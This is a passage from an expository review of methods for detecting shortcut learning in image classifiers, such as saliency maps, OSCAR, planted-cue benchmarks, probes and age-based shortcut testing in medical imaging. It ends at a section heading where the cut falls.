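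Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image datasets, then used SHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler methods, including the gradient, to predict which pixels the output was most sensitive to. All five methods were close to random guessing. However, they tested changes to single pixels of up to 10% of the pixel's range, which is much finer detail than whether a classifier uses a tag covering hundreds of pixels.

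Their alternative is to change the feature repeatedly and record the output. For one feature, their formula implies that five queries would detect a 1% effect about 92% of the time, if the feature varies by 5% and the output cannot change faster than the feature. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would need about 20,000 queries. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could search a whole photograph this way. Researchers need to choose a region first, and a heatmap can help them do so even if its scores are unreliable.

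### Comparing region rankings across models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tried to turn heatmaps into a measurement. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a model uses cues linked to a known attribute, such as a patient's sex. It compares three models:

- the model under test, which may have learned from biased data
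- a reference model for the same task, trained on data balanced by sex
- a model trained to predict sex

OSCAR divides each heatmap into regions and ranks them by average importance, then takes each region's median rank over all the test images. If the model under test uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's in ways that the reference model's ranking does not explain. OSCAR measures this with a *partial correlation*. It predicts the other two rankings from the reference ranking, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left.

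Here is a small made-up example for a classifier of hair colour, where 1 is the most important region:

| Region | Reference model | Sex model | Model under test | Share of partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3% |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 3 | −18% |
| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| Background | 4 | 3 | 4 | 35% |

The ordinary correlation between the model under test and the sex model is 0.40, and the partial correlation is 0.67. Most of the partial correlation comes from the mouth, which both models rank higher than the reference ranking predicts.

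The researchers tested hair colour in photographs of faces, pleural effusion in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. For the faces and X-rays, they made the bias extreme, with only 50 of 10,000 training images going against the link between sex and the label. Partial correlations across the three tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, to around zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. OSCAR therefore tracked the shortcut as the researchers changed its strength.

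It was also better than a simple readout at distinguishing whether a network relied on an attribute or only represented it. For one face network, a readout recovered sex almost equally well after biased training (AUC 0.982) and balanced training (AUC 0.972), although the network's worst-group accuracy was much lower after biased training.

Achara and colleagues then used the region scores to weaken features in regions linked to sex and strengthen those linked to the task.

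| Task and network | Worst-group accuracy before | After | With shuffled regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Hair colour, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Pleural effusion, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Pleural effusion, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first result is good evidence that OSCAR found regions that mattered, because shuffling them removed the benefit. The X-ray results are much weaker. The researchers suggest that signs of sex are spread across the image, partly because of the shadow of breast tissue, and that effusion does not always appear in the same place.

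OSCAR assumes that the images are roughly aligned, that the heatmaps are accurate, and that balanced training makes the reference model rely less on the shortcut. Researchers must also name the attribute and label the images for it. With those labels, they could compare accuracy across groups directly, so OSCAR is mainly useful for suggesting where in the images the cue is.

OSCAR's p-values can also make a correlation seem more significant than it is. OSCAR calculates them by shuffling the regions, which treats each region as separate evidence. But a ResNet-50 produces a Grad-CAM map of only 7 × 7 values for images of this size, and OSCAR enlarges the map before dividing it into at least 64 regions, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks.

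### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in only some of the images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the partial correlation for each image separately in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They made one map of regions linked to the attribute and another of regions linked to the task, then sorted the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, called *shortcut groups*. An image could belong partly to several groups.

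They applied this to five datasets, including Waterbirds, chest X-rays and tissue samples from different hospitals, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for each. In one group of face photographs, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, and nine of the ten showed men. The researchers displayed the groups with the highest error rates, so this example is not representative. In a fairer test, they estimated each group's error rate on half of the images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk of error. The 20% ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors.

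To test whether the regions affected the output, they covered 32 of the 256 squares in each image. The table shows how this changed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Gap before | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
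| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Chest X-rays, transformer | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Tissue samples, ResNet-50 | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |

Covering the task regions usually hurt performance the most, so those maps found parts of the image that the networks needed. The evidence for the shortcut regions is weaker. If a network relied on them, covering them should narrow the gap, but in three of these five cases the gap widened. For Waterbirds, this may be because most of the background was still visible. For the X-rays, covering the shortcut regions narrowed the ResNet-50's gap by almost the same amount as random covering did. Only the transformer's result clearly differs from random covering in the expected direction.

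Changing features inside the networks worked better. Achara and colleagues weakened the shortcut regions and strengthened the task regions. This narrowed the average gap in all ten combinations of dataset and network, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. For the Waterbirds transformer, the gap narrowed by 9.7 points and accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Repeating the process five times with new maps increased the reduction to 17.7 points. Shuffling the shortcut map widened the gap by 7.1 points, but this control weakened regions without strengthening any. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from strengthening the middle of the picture, where the birds usually are, rather than from finding the shortcut.

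The maps can also mislead. A region adds to the partial correlation if both models rank it higher than the reference ranking predicts, or if both rank it lower. In the made-up example above, the background provides 35% of the correlation because the sex model and the model under test both rank it lower than predicted. Someone who saw the background highlighted on a shortcut map might conclude that the classifier was using it, even though it was the least important region.

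## Detection methods tried on models with planted shortcuts

Researchers do not know exactly which cues an ordinary network uses, so when a heatmap highlights the background, they often cannot tell whether the network relies on the background or the heatmap is wrong. To test a detection method against a known shortcut, they can plant one. They add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, train a network that relies on it, and check whether the method reveals the tag. They also test the method on networks that do not rely on the tag.

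The method can then err by clearing a network that relies on the planted cue (a *miss*) or by flagging one that does not (a *false alarm*).

Miss rate = (shortcut networks that the method clears) / (all shortcut networks)

False-alarm rate = (sound networks that the method flags) / (all sound networks)

Both rates are needed, because a method that flags every network never misses a shortcut.

### Making sure that the network uses the cue

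A network may ignore a planted cue if it can solve the task another way. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in an earlier benchmark, where networks had to tell dogs from birds and the background always matched the animal. The benchmark's creators had assumed that a correct heatmap would highlight only the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was highly accurate on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, and both together. A heatmap that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct.

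Their solution was to make the original features less useful. With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label. The researchers then add the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most:

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.8, for example, a network that scores 95% on a large test set must be using the cue, because the original features alone would allow at most 80%. If r is 0.5, the original features carry no information about the label.

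A heatmap can also be correct when it highlights a place with no watermark. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of each picture and the other has one at the bottom. A network could recognise the second class by the lack of a watermark at the top, so a heatmap that highlights this empty strip would be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count highlighting as correct in any region that the planted cues could occupy in either class.

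Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, left the labels alone and measured each network's reliance after training. They took images without the cue that the network had assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the class with the planted cue:

Spurious score = (images that switch to the planted class) / (all images tested)

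A network counted as "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the planted cues, and as "normal" only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study. For example, if adding a tag to 1,000 X-rays moved 900 of them into the planted class, the score would be 0.9. The normal networks also serve as a control, because their low scores show that adding the cue does not by itself push a network towards the planted class.

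### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues used three sets of images. Networks had to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, or recognise ten breeds of dog. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it marked only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag read "MGH" and marked children who had not reached puberty. The blur is easy to overlook, unlike the tag and stripes.

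They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heatmaps.** They used gradient maps, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.
- **Concept activation.** A researcher supplies example images of a concept, such as a wrist or a tag. The method they used, TCAV, finds a direction in the network's activations that separates these images from others, and measures how the score for a class responds to movement in that direction.
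- **Training-point ranking.** This estimates which training images had the most influence on the network's result for a given test image.

Heatmaps were compared using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical pictures score 1 and random ones score close to 0. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 counted as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The ideal heatmap for a spurious network highlights only the planted cue. The table gives the results for hand X-rays that contained the cue.

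| Heatmap method | Spurious network and ideal map, tag | Normal network and ideal map, tag | Spurious network and ideal map, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps showed the tag reasonably well when the network relied on it, but they showed the blur poorly. They also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not rely on it, which could cause false alarms. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of spurious networks (0.76 against 0.71). Some of this similarity may come from the measure, since two mostly blank maps agree over most of their area.

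Guided Backpropagation scored highest for the tag, but this may only reflect the tag's sharp edges, since the method can produce the same heatmaps from a network with random weights.

Someone who does not know about the tag might examine only images without one. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks on such images. Very similar heatmaps would give no sign of the shortcut. On the hand X-rays, similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. The team concluded that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue. The lower figures support this only weakly, because they show that the heatmaps did differ. But a difference helps only if people can recognise it as a sign of a problem, and two normal networks might also produce quite different heatmaps.

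Concept activation testing (TCAV) caused fewer false alarms. It could reveal reliance on the tag or stripes when the researchers tested those as concepts, but it was less reliable for the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between networks with planted shortcuts and normal ones. TCAV can therefore confirm reliance on a tag only if someone already suspects the tag and tests for it.

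Training-point ranking had a similar limitation. If a test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images for a spurious network contained it too, but someone would have to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. A standard quality check could even be falsely reassuring. It measures how many top-ranked images belong to the test image's true class, and this number rose for spurious networks. Images with the planted tag all come from one class, so a network that groups them by tag can seem to have learned the class.

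### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a classifier's predictions, with one kind of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, told |
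|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unwarned participants did not clearly reject the spurious networks with any method. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group clearly rejected them, and the quantitative tests suggest that this would work only for visible cues.

SmoothGrad and TCAV helped unwarned participants slightly. With either method, the median rating of a spurious network was one point lower than that of a normal network, whereas without an explanation the two were equal. But the lower rating was 3, which is neutral, and an auditor who is neutral about a network that depends on a hospital tag has missed the shortcut. Training-point rankings lowered the ratings of both kinds of network, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the networks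 apart.

Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Specialists might do better, particularly if they know the subject of the images. However, recognising a dog takes no specialist training, so a lack of task expertise is unlikely to explain the results.

### Better results with known cues

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) were more optimistic in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They planted three types of cue in chest X-rays and tested five methods for explaining a trained network, as well as Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and Sun and colleagues concluded that both can reliably identify faulty behaviour.

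*Attri-Net* (2024) describes a test in which researchers added a tag reading "CXR-ROOM1" to training X-rays of patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The Attri-Net model produces a picture for each disease that summarises what it has learned about it, and the tag was clearly legible in the picture for cardiomegaly. It was also faintly visible in the picture for oedema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had not used oedema to decide which images to tag. The two conditions often occur together, so the tag could help to predict both.

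This summary avoids one of the problems in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, because an auditor does not need to pick an image that contains the tag. Even someone who did not expect legible words on a picture of a disease would probably notice them, but a blur or a difference in contrast would be harder to recognise. A hospital can only benefit if it uses Attri-Net as its classifier, because the method does not explain a network that somebody else has already trained.

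SHAP was also the best method in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, but the results were less encouraging. They trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds, with the labels shuffled completely (r = 0.5). The planted cue was a watermark, a blur, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, which was only possible by using the cue. Zhou and colleagues then measured the share of each heatmap's total importance that fell in the region of the cue:

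Attr% = (sum of absolute scores inside the region) / (sum of absolute scores in the whole image) × 100

None of the five methods tested came consistently close to 100%. On average, SHAP placed 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image. Randomly scattered scores would place 40% there, so SHAP clearly did better than chance, but it still placed nearly a third of the importance elsewhere.

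A figure below 100% can still be correct. A network might recognise that part of a picture is too bright or has the wrong hue by comparing it with the rest of the picture, which would then act as a suppressor variable.

Sun and colleagues also planted their own cues, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. Their success is good evidence that SHAP can confirm a suspected cue in a chest X-ray, but it does not contradict the finding that people struggle when they aren't told what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, so their results do not show how well people would have done with it.

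### Information that people cannot see

A heatmap may contain signs of a shortcut that people fail to notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues tested for such signs with a classifier instead of a human judge. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of geometric shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced each explanation, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier had found no useful information.

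The classifier did best with heatmaps and with rankings of influential training images. Surprisingly, it was most accurate on images from the planted class that lacked the cue. The heatmaps of shortcut networks must therefore have differed from those of normal networks even when there was no cue to highlight. Accuracy fell sharply when the cue was noise spread over the whole image instead of a square or a stripe.

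These results suggest that human perception was part of the problem in the user study. But the classifier learned from 70 networks known to use the same cue, which no auditor has, so it did not have to discover an unfamiliar shortcut. To use this approach on a real X-ray network, researchers would first have to guess the cue and then train many networks that rely on it. Once they had guessed the cue, it would be easier to edit it and watch the output.

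### Changing the strength of the shortcut

The networks in most of these studies relied on the cue almost completely or hardly at all. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the shortcut by adding a coloured block to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a separate classifier at each of these 11 rates. The block was always in the same position and had a different colour for each class.

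The Hide and Seek detection method measures how much a classifier relies on a real concept such as a smile. A vision-language model finds 50 images that show the concept clearly and locates it in each one. The method then hides that region and records how much the predicted probability of the class changes.

Tokas and colleagues did not measure attribution to the block itself. They reasoned that as a classifier comes to rely on the block, it should rely less on real concepts. They averaged the size of the attributions over 26 concepts for photographs of faces and 103 concepts for everyday scenes, and compared the average with an accuracy gap:

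Gap = accuracy on images without the block − accuracy on images with the block at the training rate

The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the shortcut grows stronger. A good method's average attribution should therefore correlate positively with the gap. For Hide and Seek, the correlation was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. For TCAV, it was 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. Three versions of another concept method gave some strong correlations, but no version had a positive correlation on both datasets.

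TCAV's failure here fits its partial success in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. In that study, TCAV revealed the tag when they tested the tag itself as a concept, but showed no significant difference when they tested only legitimate concepts. Tokas and colleagues tested only legitimate concepts.

Hide and Seek probably did better because it edits the image and records the real change in the output, which is close to the definition of reliance. The experiment suggests that an auditor could detect a shortcut without knowing in advance what it is, by noticing that a classifier depends surprisingly little on everything that should matter. This would be difficult in practice with a single classifier. The correlation shows that attributions fell across a series of classifiers, but an auditor with one classifier has only one average and may not know what a sound classifier would score. A low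 average could also mean that the classifier uses a legitimate concept missing from the list. Because the method has to hide a region, it cannot measure reliance on properties such as lighting.

### Searching for very small groups

The natural images that reveal a shortcut are often rare, which makes the search harder. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined how detection and repair methods cope with this. They made "poisoned" versions of four datasets, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images:

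- Squares: the task is to judge the brightness of a small red square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: the task is to recognise a smile, and the cue is the opacity of a watermark.
- CelebA Blond: the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: the task is to find breast cancer in tissue samples, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.

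In the symmetric version of each dataset, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the cue was split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other. Each minority group therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The shortcuts were strong. On the symmetric Squares data, the network was 97.5% accurate on the validation set but only 51.1% on a balanced test set.

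Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters, to recover the groups in the four datasets. They obtained labels for seven of the 12 minority groups. The table converts their percentages into counts.

| Minority group | Found, out of 10 | Other images wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark square | 10 | 0 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright square | 9 | 2 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright square | 9 | 0 |
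| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 6 | 24 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 7 | 5 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 8 | 3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 9 | 2 |

SpRAy worked well for the brightness of a plain background, but it gave no usable labels for gender, which involves many smaller features, such as hairstyle, make-up and the shape of the chin. The watermark results are more surprising, because SpRAy had found the photographer's tag in the horse images. That tag was either present or absent, whereas every face image had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

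Even for the good results, Delzer and Bender had to try many settings, plot the heatmaps as points and draw the clusters by hand, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced the results.

SpRAy also found cues that nobody had planted. In Camelyon17, it grouped images with a black bar, which by chance appeared only in healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. A strict scoring system would count these groupings as failures to find the planted cue, but the network may have used the bar or the background colour too, since the researchers know the answer only for the cue they planted.

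### Choosing a network with two images

Delzer and Bender also used the groups to repair the networks. They tried many settings for each repair method and usually kept the version with the highest average accuracy across the four groups of validation images. If a minority group has two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average by 12.5 percentage points.

Suppose a repaired network classifies half of all minority images correctly. In a symmetric dataset, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If someone tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one will get all four right and appear to be perfectly repaired.

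When Delzer and Bender used the true group labels, one method, which discourages a network from responding to the cue, raised average group accuracy on the symmetric Smiling test data from 51.3% to 68.7%. With SpRAy's labels, the chosen network reached only 57.0%. Another candidate network would have done about as well as the one chosen with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images kept it from being chosen.

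A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut. The networks had to judge a follicle's stage of growth from its layers of cells, but its size was also a good clue. A second repair method reached 76.6% with the true labels and 78.3% with SpRAy's less accurate ones, though the worse labels are unlikely to have improved the repair. With the true labels, a different setting would have reached 81.1%, but it did not score best on the validation images. Researchers who want to test a repair therefore need more images from the minority groups, even if they have to create them by editing.

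### How well planted shortcuts represent natural ones

Planted cues are usually simpler than natural ones. A planted tag sits in one place, looks the same in every image and has nothing to do with the disease. In the COVID-19 X-rays, a network could combine several cues, including the patient's position, which is partly legitimate evidence. A method that finds a tag every time could easily miss a cue that is spread over the image or mixed with signs of disease.

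Planted shortcuts also tend to be unusually strong. Zhou and colleagues removed all information about the label except the planted shortcut, so their networks had no core feature to use. Adebayo and colleagues compared networks that almost always followed the cue with networks that almost never did. Many natural networks probably fall between these extremes, as the ordinary Waterbirds network did.

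The spurious score can also miss a weaker shortcut because it counts only changes in the predicted label. For example, swapping the marker in one of the COVID-19 X-rays greatly raised the predicted probability of disease without changing the label, so that image would have added nothing to the score. A network could respond strongly to markers in many images and still count as "normal". If a detection method flagged that network, the evaluation would wrongly count the result as a false alarm.

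Delzer and Bender's datasets are a useful compromise between planted and natural shortcuts. Gender in the face photographs and the colour cast in the tissue samples are natural features, and the researchers only strengthened their link with the label. SpRAy's weaker results on these features suggest that tests with simple planted cues overestimate how well it would find natural shortcuts. But failing a planted test is more informative than passing one, because a method that cannot find a bold tag on an X-ray is unlikely to find a subtler one in the same place.

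### What a clean result is worth

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test misses shortcuts and how often it raises false alarms. The table shows made-up but plausible counts for 200 networks, 100 that rely on a shortcut and 100 that are sound.

| Shortcut and audit | Shortcut networks missed | Sound networks flagged | Networks cleared | Cleared networks that rely on the shortcut |
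|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tag, auditors know about it | 10 | 20 | 90 | 11% |
| Visible tag, auditors do not know about it | 60 | 20 | 140 | 43% |
| Blurred background, auditors do not know about it | 80 | 20 | 160 | 50% |
| Visible tag, auditors flag almost everything | 5 | 90 | 15 | 33% |

In the first row, a clean result lowers the chance that a network relies on the shortcut from 50% to 11%. In the third row, a clean result doesn't change that chance, because the auditors clear 80% of the networks that use the blur and 80% of those that don't. The auditors in the last row miss the fewest shortcuts, but a third of the networks they clear still rely on the tag, because they clear so few of the networks that don't.

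Estimating these rates takes many networks. If a method detects the planted cue in all five networks that rely on it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 30 detections out of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. Testing the same five networks on more images would not lower the 45% limit.

The rates also apply only to shortcuts and auditors like those in the experiment. A hospital that worries about an unknown difference between scanners should not use the miss rate for a visible tag that the auditors knew about. It would learn more by planting a faint change in contrast in some networks, mixing them with networks that have no planted cue, and giving them all to auditors who do not know what was planted.

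## Tests inside the network

To show that a network relies on a feature it represents, researchers have to change the activations that carry the feature and see whether the output changes. It is much easier to show that the activations carry the feature, and researchers sometimes treat this as proof that the network relies on it.

### Reading features with probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a feature from a network's activations. Researchers run labelled images through a trained network, record the activations h(x) at one layer, and train the probe on them while keeping the network itself fixed. A linear probe for the background computes

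g(x) = w · h(x) + b

and answers "water" if the result is positive. If it does well on new images, people can read the background off that layer.

Recovering the background from a layer with a probe is weak evidence that the network relies on it, because the probe has its own weights and can use activations that the network's output ignores. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that gives the bird type and one that gives the background, and the network's output copies the first. A probe would recover the background perfectly, but changing the background would never change the output.

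A probe can score well when the layer doesn't represent the feature at all. Bird type and background match in 95% of the Waterbirds training images, so a probe that used only the bird type would predict the background with 95% accuracy. Researchers therefore need to test the probe on images where the two features are independent.

A failed probe should be more informative, since later layers cannot use a cue that has disappeared from the activations, but the cue may still be there in a form the probe cannot read. Suppose an activation is 0 for land and either +1 or −1, at random, for water. If half the images show water, a linear probe can be right at most 75% of the time, while squaring the activation reveals the background every time. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in real networks. After two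 standard methods were used to remove a concept from the activations, a probe that could use squares and products sometimes still recovered it.

### Retraining the last layer

A probe for the core feature can also become part of the network. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, which keeps all but the last layer of a trained network and trains a new last layer on images where every combination of label and cue is equally common. The background no longer predicts the bird in these images, so relying on it would not improve the new layer's predictions. If the earlier layers did not represent the bird, the new layer would do no better than chance.

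In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) applied the method to a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On average, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 66.2% on UrbanCars, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. The original networks had therefore represented the birds and cars better than their predictions indicated. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned much of this before training on Waterbirds.

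Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) found signs of the core feature even in a network trained without any mismatched images (*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*). The network correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would have scored 0% on these images unless it misread some backgrounds. Such misreadings can't have been common, because the network was right on 99% and 94% of the matching images.

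Le and colleagues also studied photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions. They made a heatmap for each neuron in the layer before the output and measured how much of it fell on the patch. Some neurons mostly responded to the patch, others mostly responded to the lesion, and a third group switched between the two from image to image. They then disconnected the patch neurons, retrained the last layer on balanced data, or did both. To test the result, they inserted patches into photographs of malignant lesions.

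| Change to the network | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Benign, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 37% | 92% |
| Patch neurons disconnected | 59% | 40% | 90% |
| Last layer retrained | 75% | 51% | 81% |
| Both | 77% | 56% | 81% |

Retraining the last layer raised the lowest accuracy in the table from 37% to 51%, mostly by making the network more likely to answer "malignant", whether or not there was a patch. It did not reduce the effect of the patch, which lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 20 points before retraining and by 24 points afterwards. Disconnecting the patch neurons barely reduced the effect either, probably because the mixed neurons still carried it.

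### Demographic information in chest X-ray models

A patient's age, sex or race can also be a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured two things:

- **Encoding:** how well a linear probe could predict the patient's demographic group from the network's activations, measured by AUC.
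- **Fairness gap:** the difference between groups in how often the network missed an illness. For example, they compared patients aged 18 to 40 with patients aged 80 to 100.

Probes recovered age, race and sex from networks trained only to recognise disease. The gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points, and networks that encoded a group more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The researchers highlight correlations ranging from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and the finding that an X-ray is normal.

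Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode demographic information without using it, but they still conclude that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Some training settings might strengthen the encoding of age and also widen the performance gap between age groups for an unrelated reason, such as making the network worse at recognising unusual cases.

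The amount of demographic information a network encoded was still useful for choosing between networks. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and demographic attribute, the networks that encoded the least had smaller fairness gaps on the new data than those that had been fairest in Boston. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same pattern in a newer type of model, which encoded race more strongly than radiologists could recognise it and had larger fairness gaps than they did.

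### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed the encoding on purpose and watched whether unfairness followed. In their main example, networks had to recognise pleural effusion, and the suspected shortcut was the patient's age. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the network a second output that predicts the patient's age. Both outputs share all the earlier layers.
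2. Train the shared layers with the combined gradient ∇(disease loss) + λ∇(age loss). A positive λ makes them encode age more strongly, and a negative λ pushes information about age out.
3. Repeat this for 25 values of λ, with five training runs for each, to get 125 networks.
4. Fix the shared layers of each network and train a new linear probe for age on them. The probe's average error in years measures the encoding, with a larger error meaning weaker encoding.
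5. Measure each network's unfairness, discard networks with an AUC below 0.8, and correlate unfairness with the probe's error. If networks that encode less age are consistently fairer, age is acting as a shortcut.

The measure of unfairness, called *separation*, describes how the network's errors change with age. Brown and colleagues fitted one logistic curve to the predictions for patients with the condition and another to those for patients without it. If β₁ and β₀ are the slopes of these curves per year of age, then:

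s = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

A value of 0 means that error rates have no steady trend with age. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade, since e^(10 × 0.01) = 1.105.

To check the method, the researchers made two more datasets by removing some training images, one in which patients with effusion were much older than the others and one in which the two groups were about the same age. They also applied the method to a network that recognises skin conditions, including acne.

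| Data | Difference in average age, with and without the condition | Correlation of unfairness with the age probe's error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, balanced | Close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

For effusion, the correlation strengthened with the link between age and disease, as it should if the method detects shortcuts. The experiment also shows that a probe's accuracy alone is not enough to identify an unfair network. Among networks whose probes predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, only those trained on biased data were seriously unfair. Their average separation was 0.0384, or 47% per decade, compared with 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, for those trained on balanced data.

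Brown and colleagues also tested whether networks used race when recognising an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.47), and some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original network.

### When the shortcut was not to blame

The network missed acne more often in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on its fairness. Removing age information from the network would therefore be unlikely to solve the problem. Without this result, anyone would probably have blamed a shortcut, because the network encoded age strongly and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others.

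Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes. A condition may look different in some groups of patients, the training data may contain too few examples from them, or their labels may be less accurate. The remedy would then be more or better images of older patients with acne.

The evidence that age was not a shortcut for the acne network is weaker than the researchers imply. The acne correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 for the original effusion data, where they count age as a shortcut. The verdicts differ because the p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05. A safer conclusion is that a shortcut through age explains at most a small part of the acne network's unfairness.

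The test has other limits. It evaluates a way of training networks, and the hospital's own network is only one of many that this training could produce. It also requires every patient's age. Removing information about age may damage other features, because signs of ageing in the bones or heart can overlap with signs of disease. On the original effusion data, the networks that encoded less age were slightly fairer but also less accurate. To allow for this, Brown and colleagues count reliance on age as a shortcut only if it worsens fairness without considerably improving accuracy.

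### Replacing a cue's activations

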